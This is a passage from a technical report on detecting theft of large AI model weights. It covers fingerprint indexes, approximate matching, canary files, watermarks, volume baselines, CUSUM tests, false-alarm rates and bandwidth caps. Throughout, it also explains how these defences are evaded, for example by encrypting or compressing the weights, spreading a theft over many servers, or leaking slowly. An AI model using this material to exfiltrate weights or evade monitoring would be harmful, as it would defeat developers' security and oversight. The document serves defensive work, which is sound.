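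Their method computes a rolling hash for every sequence of $k$ characters, then slides a window of $w$ consecutive hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window, choosing the rightmost if there is a tie. In their example, a list of 17 hashes begins 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50. With windows of four hashes, the same 17 is the smallest value in each of the first three windows, so they produce one fingerprint. The whole list produces five fingerprints.

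The choice of hashes depends only on the window's contents, so the same data produces the same fingerprints wherever it appears. The method always finds any shared run of at least $w + k - 1$ characters, because such a run fills at least one whole window. On random data it keeps about $2/(w+1)$ of the hashes.

For weights, the developer could hash sequences of 64 bytes and use windows of 4,033 hashes. Any unchanged run of 4,096 bytes would then produce a match, and both the index and the proxy would keep only about one hash in 2,000.

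### The size of the index

Dividing 2 TB into 4 KB blocks produces

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{4{,}096} \approx 488 \text{ million}$$

fingerprints. A compact way to store them is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a fingerprint, the software uses several hash functions to pick positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To look up a fingerprint, it checks the same positions. If any of them is 0, the fingerprint was never added. If all are 1, it probably was, but other fingerprints may have set those bits by coincidence.

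For $n$ fingerprints and an error rate of $p$, the best Bloom filter needs

$$m = \frac{-n \ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits. At an error rate of one in a billion, this is 43.1 bits per fingerprint with 30 hash functions, or about 2.6 GB for the whole model. An ordinary server can hold that in memory. The winnowed index has about twice as many fingerprints and needs 5.3 GB. A plain list of 8-byte hashes for the 4 KB blocks would take up 3.9 GB, so the Bloom filter's saving is useful but not essential.

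Checking traffic on a fast link is a bigger constraint than the size of the index. A 10-gigabit link carries about 305,000 blocks of 4 KB per second, and looking up that many is easy. But if the index contains fixed blocks, the proxy has to roll a 4 KB window over the traffic and look up the hash at every byte, because the blocks could be shifted by any amount. That means 1.25 billion lookups per second, probably too many for one server. Winnowing reduces the number to about 620,000, although the proxy still has to compute a rolling hash at every byte.

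More lookups also cause more false alarms. If one lookup in a billion produces a false match, 305,000 lookups per second produce one about every hour, and 1.25 billion produce more than one every second. The developer can make false alarms much rarer by requiring two matches at the right distance from each other. If errors are independent, even the byte-by-byte method would then produce a false alarm only about once in 25 years on a full link. A stolen shard should still trigger the alarm easily, because it contains more than a million indexed blocks.

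Some innocent files share data with the model. Many files contain long runs of zeros, and a model that started from a public one may still contain some of the public model's tensors unchanged. Shapira and colleagues had a similar problem with disclaimers and standard forms in confidential documents, so they dropped any fingerprint that also appeared in a set number of non-confidential documents. An AI developer could do the same with a collection of public models. Unrelated models probably share little data. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility* (2024) examined 900 pre-trained models and found that duplicate layers made up only 5.72% of the storage, with similarly little duplication among smaller chunks.

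Authorised transfers are a more common source of unwanted alarms. Some developers train a model at several sites at once and send updated weights between sites over ordinary networks. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a training run that sent 62 GB of weights to other machines in every round, taking 14 minutes on average. A fingerprint detector would correctly identify all of this traffic as weights, so the developer needs a list of approved senders and destinations.

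### Detecting altered copies

Exact hashes fail when the data changes slightly on the way out. Digital forensics addresses this problem with approximate matching, a family of methods for finding objects that resemble each other or are contained in one another (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, *Approximate Matching*). Breitinger and Baggili (2014), in *File Detection on Network Traffic Using Approximate Matching*, applied it to single network packets and processed over 650 megabits per second, with false-positive rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. A full 10-gigabit link carries about 850,000 large packets per second. If those rates hold for each packet, the link would produce between 9 and 85 false matches every second, so a detector would have to wait for many matches in one connection before flagging it.

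In *Fast Detection of Transformed Data Leaks*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues developed a method that also uses the order of the data. They believe commercial tools mostly count how many short byte sequences a transfer shares with a protected document and ignore where those sequences occur. If the protected text is "abcdefg", a transfer containing "efg", "cde" and "abc" in separate places shares three of its five three-letter sequences, even though nobody copied the text.

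Their detector hashes every 3-byte sequence in both the document and the traffic. It then samples the hashes much as winnowing does, keeping those among the 10 smallest in a moving window of 100. This keeps about 12% of the hashes. The detector then aligns the two samples with an algorithm similar to those biologists use to compare DNA. The algorithm adds points for matches and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps. Where sampling has left out part of the data, it uses the hashes on either side to estimate whether that part matches.

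To test the alignment detector, the researchers used 50 emails from the energy company Enron as protected documents and 950 others as innocent traffic. They sent the protected emails through the blogging software WordPress, which replaced every space with a plus sign. The alignment detector caught all of the altered emails, while a detector that counted shared 8-byte sequences caught 63.8%. The researchers report false-positive rates of 0.8% and 8.9%, respectively, but they define the rate as the share of alarms that are false, rather than the share of innocent transfers that raise an alarm.

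In a harder test, the researchers replaced one byte in every eight with a random value. At a suitable threshold, the alignment detector still caught over 80% of the leaks, while the counting detector caught none. Sequence length probably explains much of the difference, since nearly all of the counting detector's 8-byte sequences would contain a changed byte, while many of the alignment detector's 3-byte sequences would survive. The alignment detector also found fragments of only 32 bytes within 1 KB of other data.

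The method is far too slow to protect a whole model. On a graphics processor with 448 cores, a small number by current standards, the alignment step handled 426 megabits of traffic per second with 250 KB of protected data, but only 44 with 2.5 MB. Both figures are for a sampling rate of 3%, and the speed fell even faster at 12%. If speed keeps falling in proportion, protecting 2 TB would reduce it to about 55 bits per second. A newer processor would be much faster, but it would not provide the speedup of more than a hundred million times needed for a 10-gigabit link.

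Shu and colleagues tested accuracy on emails and source code, and designed the method for accidental leaks, excluding malicious insiders and attackers who encrypt the data first. Weights also change differently from text. Inserting words or formatting into a document shifts everything after them, whereas editing a model usually changes some values without moving any weights. A developer could therefore use ordinary fingerprints to find which part of the model a transfer resembles, then compare the two value by value without having to align them.

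### Matching the four test files

The plain BF16 file matches almost everywhere. Splitting it into pieces, renaming it or removing its header leaves nearly all its fingerprints intact.

The 4-bit file doesn't match the BF16 index, because quantisation replaces every weight with a new code. It matches only if the developer has indexed that exact 4-bit version. Indexing it is easy if the developer made the file to run the model more cheaply. The developer could also create 4-bit versions with popular tools at their default settings and index each one, which would take about 0.7 GB of memory per version. But changing the size of the weight groups changes most of the codes, and some quantisation methods adjust the codes using sample text that the thief can choose.

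The compressed file doesn't match either, unless the proxy expands it first. The developer could also index the output of common compression programs, but a different setting or program version may produce different bytes.

The encrypted file can't match any index prepared in advance, since its bytes depend on a key that only the thief has.

| Test file | Matches the BF16 index? | What would produce a match |
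|---|---|---|
| Plain BF16 | Yes | The original index, 2.6 GB |
| Quantised to 4 bits | No | An index of that exact version, about 0.7 GB |
| Losslessly compressed | No | Expanding the file first |
| Encrypted | No | Decrypting it with the thief's key |

Fingerprint matching therefore detects fewer altered copies of the weights than statistical tests, which can still identify the 4-bit file as non-random. But a match is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the transfer contains the developer's own data and which shard the data came from.

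### New checkpoints

A model's weights change throughout training, so an index of last week's checkpoint may not match today's. How quickly the index becomes outdated depends on how many weights change and how long the indexed blocks are.

At some stages of training, few BF16 weights change at each step. Miahi and Belilovsky studied five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. On average, about 99% of the weights were bit-for-bit identical from one step to the next, and over eight steps more than 98% were.

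This happens because BF16 is too coarse to represent such small updates. For example, a weight of 0.01171875 is about 0.00006 from the next BF16 value, so it has to move by about 0.00003 before it rounds to a new one. With typical settings, one update is at most roughly 0.000003, so the weight would need about ten steps to change even if every update moved it in the same direction. Training software usually accumulates these small updates in a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights.

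*AuroraRL* (2026) also found that in an eight-billion-parameter model, only 1.27% of the weights that received an update changed in BF16. *NeMo-DCR* (2026), which concerns trillion-parameter models, reports that few BF16 values change per step. More weights may change at other stages of training. *BitSnap* (2025) compared two consecutive training steps of GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, and found that 15% of the 16-bit weights differed.

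Even a 1% change ruins an index of 4 KB blocks. Each block contains 2,048 weights, and its hash changes if any one of them does. If the changes are spread at random, the chance that a block survives is

$$0.99^{2048} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-9},$$

so fewer than one of the 488 million blocks would be expected to match after a single step. A 64-byte block contains only 32 weights, and its chance of surviving is 72%.

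The changes add up over a stage of training. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) compared released models before and after such stages. In a model with one billion parameters, 48% of the weights were unchanged. In models with seven to eight billion, 26% to 79% were unchanged after reinforcement learning or a related method that trains on people's preferences between answers. The table applies the same calculation to these figures.

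| Weights unchanged | 4 KB blocks that match | 64-byte blocks that match | 16-byte blocks that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | one in a billion | 72% | 92% |
| 85% | none | 0.6% | 27% |
| 79% | none | 0.05% | 15% |
| 48% | none | almost none | 0.3% |
| 26% | none | none | 0.002% |

The developer can use short blocks without enlarging the index by storing one 16-byte block from every 4 KB of the file, which still makes 488 million fingerprints. A 5 GB shard contains 1.2 million of these blocks. If 48% of its weights are unchanged, about 3,400 blocks should match. By comparison, the Bloom filter would produce about five false matches if the proxy checked every byte position. At 26%, only about 25 blocks should match, so the proxy would also have to check that they are the right distances apart. Real changes are spread unevenly, and tensors that change less than average would match more often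 than the table suggests.

The simplest solution is to index every checkpoint when the training software saves it. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured for whole files, reading and hashing 2 TB takes about five minutes, and a hundred checkpoints would need 260 GB of Bloom filters. This covers the files an employee could copy from disk, but not weights that an intruder copies from a machine's memory between saves or weights that a thief has trained further before sending.

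### Matching only signs and exponents

Small updates mostly affect the last few bits of a weight, so a fingerprint that ignores those bits should last longer. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (Waddington and Constantinescu, 2025) compared successive checkpoints of the 176-billion-parameter open model BLOOM. The five lowest bits, all in the mantissa, kept changing even near the end of training. The five highest exponent bits rarely changed, and sign changes became less common as training progressed. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models with their fine-tuned versions, and the sign almost never changed there.

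To use this, the proxy would drop the mantissa from each weight and hash only the sign and exponent. Each exponent covers 128 BF16 values of either sign, so a weight that moves to a neighbouring value gets a new exponent only about once in 128 times. Very small weights do so more often. If the overall rate is about one in 100, a training step that changes 1% of the weights would change the exponents of only 0.01%. A 4 KB block of 2,048 weights would then have about an 81% chance of keeping all its exponents, compared with a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping all its full weight values.

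Discarding the mantissa still leaves enough information to identify the model. The sign and exponent together carry about 3.6 bits per weight, so a run of 32 weights carries over 100 bits. Accidental matches between unrelated models should therefore be extremely rare.

This method would probably help a great deal with recent checkpoints, but it is uncertain how well it would work after a long stage of training, when many weights have moved much further than one BF16 step. Neither study reports how many weights change exponent, which a developer would need to know to choose a block length. The developer could measure this on its own checkpoints in an afternoon.

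A slower check could then confirm a partial match. Once the developer has used a few fingerprints to locate where a captured piece belongs in the original model, they can compute the "bit distance" between the piece and the same part of the original. Wang and colleagues define the bit distance between two models as the average number of bits that differ per weight. They classified models as related if the distance was below 4 out of 16 bits, and were right 93.5% of the time.

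None of this works on the compressed or encrypted files unless the proxy can recover the weights first. The 4-bit file has no BF16 exponents to compare. It preserves most signs, but the proxy would have to decode the 4-bit format to read them, and weights that round to zero would lose their signs.

### Canary files

A developer can also plant a decoy model among its files to reveal a theft. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy that sends an alert when someone loads it. The developer puts the decoy in a private storage area where no authorised user should need it, so any alert deserves an investigation.

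The decoy relies on Pickle, an older Python file format that can run code when a program opens it. Security engineers normally consider this a serious flaw, because a malicious model file can take over the machine that loads it. NVIDIA uses the same flaw for defence by adding code that looks up a unique internet hostname. A monitoring service called Thinkst Canary reports the lookup to the developer. The model otherwise works normally.

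The alert comes when someone loads the model, not when the file leaves the network, so the thief may already have had a copy for weeks. If the thief loads it on a machine with no internet connection, the lookup never reaches the monitoring service. The method also doesn't work with safetensors files, which store tensors without any code. NVIDIA recommends safer formats like safetensors and presents canaries as an extra defence for organisations that still use Pickle.

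A decoy can also help detect theft at the network boundary. The developer could fill a safetensors file with worthless but realistic weights, give it an attractive name, and add its fingerprints to the proxy's index. Staff may have legitimate reasons to send the real model out of the network but would have none to send the decoy, so a match would be a clear sign of trouble. A thief who encrypts everything would avoid this alarm too, although the storage system could still record that someone had opened the decoy.

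### Forensic watermarks

A forensic watermark is a message hidden in a model's weights. If a stolen copy turns up, the developer can read the message to find out where the copy came from, but the watermark doesn't detect a theft in progress. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, embedded 128 bits, which could record the time and the server or data centre.

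Their method makes tiny changes to many weights in a layer. For each bit of the message, a secret pattern determines which weights go up and which go down. To read the bit, the developer adds up the weights, reversing the sign of those that the pattern lowered. The original weights largely cancel out, while the changes add up in the same direction.

With $R$ weights of standard deviation $\sigma$, the original values leave random noise of about $\sigma\sqrt{R}$ in the total. Brown and colleagues set the size of each change to $6\sigma/\sqrt{R}$, so the changes add up to

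$$R \times \frac{6\sigma}{\sqrt{R}} = 6\sigma\sqrt{R},$$

six times the noise. If a bit is spread over a million weights, it changes each of them by only 0.6% of a standard deviation. The message also includes extra bits that allow the reader to correct errors.

Brown and colleagues embedded a watermark in one layer of a language model, which took a tenth of a second, then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the watermark's bits were wrong afterward, and error correction recovered the complete message. The fine-tuning was light, and they didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove the watermark.

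Watermarks and fingerprints can interfere with each other, because a different watermark on every server makes each copy a slightly different file. If the watermark is confined to one layer, the rest of the model still matches a common index.

Compression and encryption don't affect the watermark, since the thief has to undo both before using the model. It should also survive 4-bit quantisation, because the rounding errors are small compared with the spread of the weights, though this would need testing. The developer can read the watermark only after obtaining the stolen weights, which may never happen if the thief runs the model privately.

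## Detecting theft by volume, and the cost of false alarms

Encryption defeats both fingerprints and statistical tests but hardly changes a file's size, so a defender can count outbound bytes without the thief's key or an intercepting proxy.

### Flow records

Routers can count the bytes sent by writing a flow record for each connection. Each record gives the endpoints, time and byte count, and typically the network ports and protocol, according to *Network Anomaly Detection* (2010). A stolen shard would appear as a single record showing, for example, that one machine sent 5 GB to an outside address at 2:10 a.m.

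*Unified Host and Network Data Set* (2017), a collection of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes methods based on flow records as "encryption-agnostic". It also notes that even a large organisation can collect and store the records with little equipment. Some routers examine only a sample of packets, but this has little effect on size estimates for large files. A 5 GB shard takes about 3.4 million packets, so a router that samples one in 1,000 still records about 3,400 of them, enough to estimate the size to within about 2%.

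Sending a backup from a machine looks the same by volume as sending a stolen model of the same size, so the defender has to judge whether that machine would normally send that much.

### Baselines and ratios

The usual approach is to learn a baseline for each machine. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025) describes the normal traffic on each network link by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and points out that $\sigma$ also measures how well the defender can predict the link. A day's traffic $x$ then gets the score

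$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If a server averages 100 GB of outbound traffic a day with a standard deviation of 10 GB, a 130 GB day has a z-score of 3. If daily volume followed a Gaussian distribution, a day at least that high would occur by chance about once every two years.

The baseline also has to allow for the time of day. Suppose a server sends 10 GB an hour, except at 2 a.m., when it sends a 500 GB backup. Over all 24 hours, the mean is about 30 GB and the standard deviation about 98 GB. The backup is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean and raises an alarm every night. A theft of 200 GB at noon brings that hour's total to 210 GB, which is only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. A separate baseline for each hour would flag the theft but not the backup.

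Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large provider's network based on Google's published designs. The simulated attacks included model weight theft, but the 39 cases that tested volume baselines were bulk database reads and unusual copying between data centres. Baselines that did not vary by hour raised alarms on nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 copying cases. Hourly baselines, as part of a larger detection system, found 29 of the 39 cases without adding any false alarms. Canale added them after noticing that the original system missed these attacks, so the result probably somewhat overstates how well they would work on new attacks.

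Another measure compares how much a machine sends with how much it receives. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack and defence techniques, describes this method in *Per Host Download-Upload Ratio Analysis*. The method sets a baseline for the ratio over a period such as three hours, a day or a week, and raises an alert when the ratio passes a threshold. A laptop that downloads 2 GB a day and uploads 100 MB has a download-to-upload ratio of 20. If it also uploads a 5 GB shard, the ratio drops to about 0.4. The ratio allows for busier days, because uploads and downloads tend to rise together. It is less useful for a storage server that regularly sends large files.

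### Cumulative-sum tests

A daily threshold misses a theft that adds a little each day. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses:

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k\bigr).$$

Here $x_t$ is the amount sent on day $t$, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long quiet period can't offset the extra traffic from a later theft. The test raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a limit $h$. Common settings are half a standard deviation for $k$ and five standard deviations for $h$.

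For the server that sends 100 GB a day with a standard deviation of 10 GB, $k$ is 5 GB and $h$ is 50 GB. In this run, a thief sends an extra 20 GB a day, starting on day 4.

| Day | Sent (GB) | Sent − 105 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | 108 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 101 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 118 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 112 | 7 | 20 |
| 6 | 127 | 22 | 42 |
| 7 | 116 | 11 | 53 (alarm) |

None of these days reaches 130 GB, so a threshold of three standard deviations would have missed the whole theft. The cumulative sum raises the alarm after the thief has taken 80 GB, or 4% of the plain BF16 file.

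A slower theft takes longer to detect. The next table gives approximate average detection times for the same server, assuming its daily totals are Gaussian and independent.

| Extra data per day | Time to send 2 TB | Average wait for an alarm | Stolen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB | 100 days | 4 days | 80 GB |
| 10 GB | 200 days | 10 days | 100 GB |
| 5 GB | 400 days | 38 days | 190 GB |
| 2.5 GB | 800 days | 142 days | 355 GB |

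In every row, the alarm usually comes long before the thief has the full 2 TB. The margin is much smaller if the thief can shrink the file. Brown and colleagues report that compression designed for theft can make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of performance, if the thief briefly retrains the model afterwards. At 16 times, the 2 TB file shrinks to 125 GB, which takes about 13 days to send at 10 GB a day, hardly longer than the average wait for an alarm. At 100 times, the thief would finish in two days, usually before any alarm.

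These settings also cause a false alarm about once every 940 days on each server, so 10,000 servers would produce about 11 false alarms a day.

Real traffic also grows and changes, so the defender has to keep updating $\mu$. If the update includes days when a theft is under way, the theft gradually becomes part of the baseline for normal traffic. Estimating $\mu$ from an older period avoids this but causes more false alarms whenever a machine gets new work.

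### A test on a real network

*Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection* (Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2016) tested volume-based detection on a real organisation's network with about 10,000 active machines. The study is old, but more recent work with comparable detail on real traffic is hard to find. The network produced about 140 million flow records a day, which took up 1.7 GB, and one ordinary server analysed each day's records in about two minutes.

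The researchers chose not to use a fixed threshold because the traffic was heavy-tailed: most machines sent little, and a few sent enormous amounts. Their system ranks all machines by suspicion once a day, so that analysts can investigate those at the top. It measures how much each machine uploaded, how many outside connections it opened and how many outside addresses it contacted. The score combines three things:

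- how far the machine is from the average machine on the network
- how much it has changed from its own median over the previous 14 days
- how unusual the kind of change is, such as more data going to fewer addresses

To test the ranking, the researchers added artificial thefts to the real records. On each of 140 days they picked seven machines, from very quiet to very busy, and added between 50 MB and 10 GB to each one's uploads. The table shows the affected machine's median rank, where 1 is the most suspicious, for some combinations of machine and added volume.

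| Machine's normal upload that day | 200 MB theft | 1 GB theft | 10 GB theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 25% of machines | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Median | 37.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Above 95% of machines | 96 | 31 | 5 |
| Above 99% of machines | 46 | 29 | 7 |

Ranking machines by bytes uploaded did much worse for machines that usually upload little. A 1 GB theft from the median machine had a median rank of 34, because the same heavy uploaders were at the top every day.

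The study doesn't report detection or false-alarm rates, but the ranks imply approximate ones. If analysts investigated the top 50 machines every day, they would find a 1 GB theft on at least half the days, even from busy machines. When one machine is leaking, at least 49 of the 50 investigations would be false alarms, or about 0.5% of all machines per day. With only five investigations a day, analysts would still find a 10 GB theft on at least half the days for six of the seven machines.

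The ranks don't support Marchetti and colleagues' claim that their system would always detect a theft of 500 MB a day. For a machine busier than 95% of the others, the median rank was 48.5, so analysts who checked the top 50 machines could have missed the theft on nearly half the days. Each artificial theft also lasted only one day, so the study doesn't show what happens when a slow theft becomes part of the machine's own 14-day history.

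### The 2 TB model on different machines

All the thefts in that study were far smaller than a large model. The busiest machine on one test day sent about 47 GB, and a plain BF16 file of 2 TB is more than 40 times that. It is also roughly 300,000 times the 6.4 MB or so that the median machine normally sent in a day. Almost any volume test would catch a full copy leaving a quiet machine. However, the transfer would take only 27 minutes on a 10-gigabit link, so a system that ranks machines once a day would report it too late to stop it.

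The same theft is much harder to detect on a machine that already sends terabytes a day. Suppose a data-transfer server sends 5 TB a day with a standard deviation of 1 TB. An extra 2 TB in one day scores 2, and a score that high would occur by chance about eight times a year. If the thief spreads the 2 TB over ten days, each day scores only 0.2 more than usual. A CUSUM test with the same settings would take about 200 days on average to raise an alarm, so it would be of little use against a ten-day theft.

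Spreading the theft over many machines hides it from per-machine baselines. In Rinberg and colleagues' example of 10,000 inference servers, each server leaks only 200 MB. If each server normally sends 2 GB a day with a standard deviation of 0.4 GB, the leak is half a standard deviation.

The defender can add up the traffic of all 10,000 servers, which is normally 20 TB a day. The servers all get busier when more customers use the service, so their traffic tends to rise and fall together. If demand makes the total vary by 10%, its standard deviation is 2 TB, the same size as the theft. If the servers varied independently, the standard deviation would be only 40 GB, and an extra 2 TB would be easy to detect.

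Brown and colleagues note that an inference server does one predictable job, which should make unusual traffic easier to notice, but that its load varies widely, which can hide a theft. A developer can remove much of that variation by dividing the bytes sent by the number of words or images generated. If customers double their use, both numbers double and the ratio stays the same. This works only if the count of words or images comes from a machine the thief doesn't control.

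For these methods, the four test files differ only in size. The encrypted copy is as easy to detect as the plain one, but the 4-bit copy is harder to detect because it is a quarter of the size.

### 10,000 alerts a day

If a company makes 10 million outbound transfers a day and its detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector will produce 10,000 false alerts a day. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the company would need more than 200 analysts working eight-hour days.

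*Network Traffic Anomalies Detection and Identification with Flow Monitoring* (2010) warns that staff who tire of frequent false alarms may ignore the system or turn it off. *Generalized Insider Attack Detection Implementation using NetFlow Data* (2020) reports that high false-alarm rates kept companies from adopting earlier network anomaly detectors.

Bayes' rule shows how much one alert is worth. Let $\pi$ be the share of transfers that are thefts, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The probability that an alert is a real theft is

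$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)} .$$

If a theft happens once in 1,000 days, or a little under three years, and consists of a single transfer, then $\pi$ is one in 10 billion. With a detection rate of 90%,

$$P = \frac{0.9 \times 10^{-10}}{0.9 \times 10^{-10} + 0.001} \approx 9 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 11 million. A theft in 400 separate shards would cause about 360 real alerts instead of one, but they would still be mixed with 10 million false ones over the 1,000 days. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the result. For one alert in ten to be real in the single-transfer case, the false-alarm rate would have to be below one in a billion.

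A more accurate detector helps less than one might expect. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of only 0.006% for recognising traffic from I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. On 10 million transfers a day, that rate would still produce 600 false alerts. (The detector looks for one kind of network traffic, not for large volumes, so the rate is only an illustration.)

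A second stage then separates data theft from ordinary browsing within the I2P traffic. It caught 92.85% of the thefts and wrongly flagged 12.57% of the innocent sessions. In the test, 94% of its alerts were correct, but about two-thirds of the sessions were thefts. If only one session in 1,000 were a theft, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

### Combining signals and narrowing the network

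A company can require two signs of theft before it raises an alert. Suppose the second sign is that the machine has never sent data to this destination before, and that this is true of 80% of thefts and 1% of innocent transfers. If the two signs are independent, both occur in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of thefts and 0.001% of innocent transfers. The company misses more thefts, but the number of false alerts falls from 10,000 a day to 100.

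It can also monitor fewer machines. If the servers that store weights make only 1,000 outbound transfers a day, the original detector produces one false alert a day. The table again assumes that one theft occurs every 1,000 days, in a single transfer that passes through the monitored machines.

| What the company monitors | Thefts detected | False alerts | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
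| Whole network, volume only | 90% | 10,000 a day | 1 in 11 million |
| Whole network, both signs | 72% | 100 a day | 1 in 139,000 |
| Weight servers, volume only | 90% | 1 a day | 1 in 1,100 |
| Weight servers, both signs | 72% | 1 every 100 days | 1 in 15 |

Narrowing the network helps more than the second sign here, and it doesn't reduce detection as long as the weights are only on the monitored servers. A copy on a researcher's laptop would be outside the monitored group. An analyst has time to investigate even one false alert a day properly.

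The independence assumption is probably optimistic. A company that moves its backups to a new provider will send a large volume to a new destination, showing both signs at once. New destinations are also common on a general network. In Marchetti and colleagues' data, machines contacted about two million outside addresses only once in a day, partly because cloud providers use so many addresses.

Canale tested a more flexible way to combine signals. The system keeps a risk value $r$ between 0 and 1 for each person, machine or service, and each new signal with weight $w$ raises it:

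$$r \leftarrow 1 - (1-r)(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{s}{1 + f_d/10},$$

where $s$ is the signal's own score and $f_d$ is how many times a day its rule fires. A volume signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 if its rule fires ten times a day. Adding a second signal with a weight of 0.5 brings the risk to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is the alert threshold. If the volume rule fired 150 times a day, its weight would be only 0.05 and the two signals together would not reach the threshold. Risk halves every six hours, so unrelated events on different days don't add up. That also limits its use against slow thefts.

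In the simulation, giving less weight to frequently triggered rules cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day, while the share of attacks detected stayed at 62%. Linking signals from related people and machines raised detection from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several parts of the system, with false alarms limited to ten a day.

In the same simulation, Canale multiplied the number of people and the traffic by ten. The share of attacks that one combined system found within the limit of ten false alarms fell from 62% to 32%, because the analysts had more innocent events to distinguish from attacks. Computing power wasn't the obstacle, since the processing needed per event stayed the same.

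Companies increasingly use language models to sort alerts. In Canale's tests, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also discarded 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had found. A more cautious design sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model dismiss only the others. It found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17% of attacks of types that its rules hadn't been tuned for. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated logs that record every layer of the system, so a real company should expect worse results. On real login records from Los Alamos, Canale's systems found hired attackers' activity only once within the allowed number of false alarms.

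### A physical cap on outbound data

A developer can instead limit how much data can leave. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that others have proposed such limits because a leading model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. Brown and colleagues call upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

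The most detailed proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard meant to protect models against the most capable state attackers. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and security specialists. The standard places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a network that has no outside connections. Its guidance on NIST control SC-7(10) requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave.

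The standard treats this physical cap as the hard limit and monitoring as an addition. Developers should also track bandwidth use, analyse traffic profiles and look for hidden data, but the cap has to hold even if all of these fail. The cap comes first because it limits even thefts that nobody detects. It doesn't have to distinguish a theft from a backup, so it produces no false alarms and the rarity of theft doesn't matter. The drawback is that legitimate work has to fit under the same limit.

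If the smallest usable copy of the model has size $M$ and the cap is $C$ per day, a complete theft takes at least $M/C$ days. A cap of 1 GB a day gives these times:

| Copy of the model | Size | Minimum time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BF16 | 2 TB | 5.5 years |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 1.4 years |
| Losslessly compressed | 1.3 TB | 3.6 years |
| Encrypted | 2 TB | 5.5 years |
| Compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 4 months |

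The last row should determine the cap, since a thief can choose the smallest copy that still works. For the theft of the 125 GB copy to take a year, the cap would have to be about 340 MB a day, or about 55 MB a day for weights compressed by a factor of 100.

A cap of 340 MB is enough for roughly 11,000 legitimate users if each receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 KB, which Brown and colleagues estimate is typical. The standard suggests ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and processing results inside the enclave before sending them out.

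Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap depends on the assumption that the weights are substantially larger than the legitimate output that crosses the boundary. If they aren't, the developer needs other controls under the standard. The assumption is reasonable for the standard's main use case, a laboratory that uses its best model internally to automate AI research.

A cap on output is much less reasonable for a popular public service. With 100 million users a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, ten pages of text per user comes to 3 TB a day, more than the whole model. One image per user raises the total to about 150 TB. A cap that allows this much output can't prevent the theft of a 125 GB file, although it still prevents a thief from adding much to the normal traffic.

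The thief would then have to hide the weights in answers to accounts they control. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief can use at most 0.2% of the users and a tenth of the data in each answer. Those limits would let out 600 MB a day from a text-only service, so the 125 GB copy would take about seven months, compared with about four days for a service with images. These estimates depend on the developer checking that outgoing data consists of normal answers, for example with replay checks.

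A cap also gives the defender more time to detect the thief. If the defender has a fixed chance $p$ of detecting the thief each day, the thief's chance of finishing a theft that lasts $T$ days is $(1-p)^T$. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a four-day theft succeeds 96% of the time and a one-year theft less than 3% of the time. Brown and colleagues use this formula with a daily chance of 0.1%, which would let a one-year theft succeed about 69% of the time. They acknowledge that the real chance of detection should depend on how active the thief is.

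The cap is hardest to reconcile with training a model at several sites. The standard doesn't allow direct network connections between enclaves, and any transfer too large for the cap must go on encrypted physical media. The training run mentioned earlier, which sent 62 GB of weights to other machines each round, would need two months per round under a cap of 1 GB a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day on physical disks, but they call this speculative and list distributed training among the open questions.

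They also don't specify how large the cap should be, saying only that it should depend on the size of the model and the threat. A developer with several enclaves would have to consider them together, because a thief who has broken into ten enclaves holding the same weights could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish ten times sooner.

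## Checking that traffic is what it claims to be

A popular AI service sends out too much data for a tight cap, so its developer needs another way to check that the traffic consists of genuine answers. The developer can work out what each transfer should contain and block anything that doesn't match, rather than searching for weights. The hard part is working out what to expect. Encrypting the weights doesn't help a thief, because ciphertext doesn't match the expected content either.

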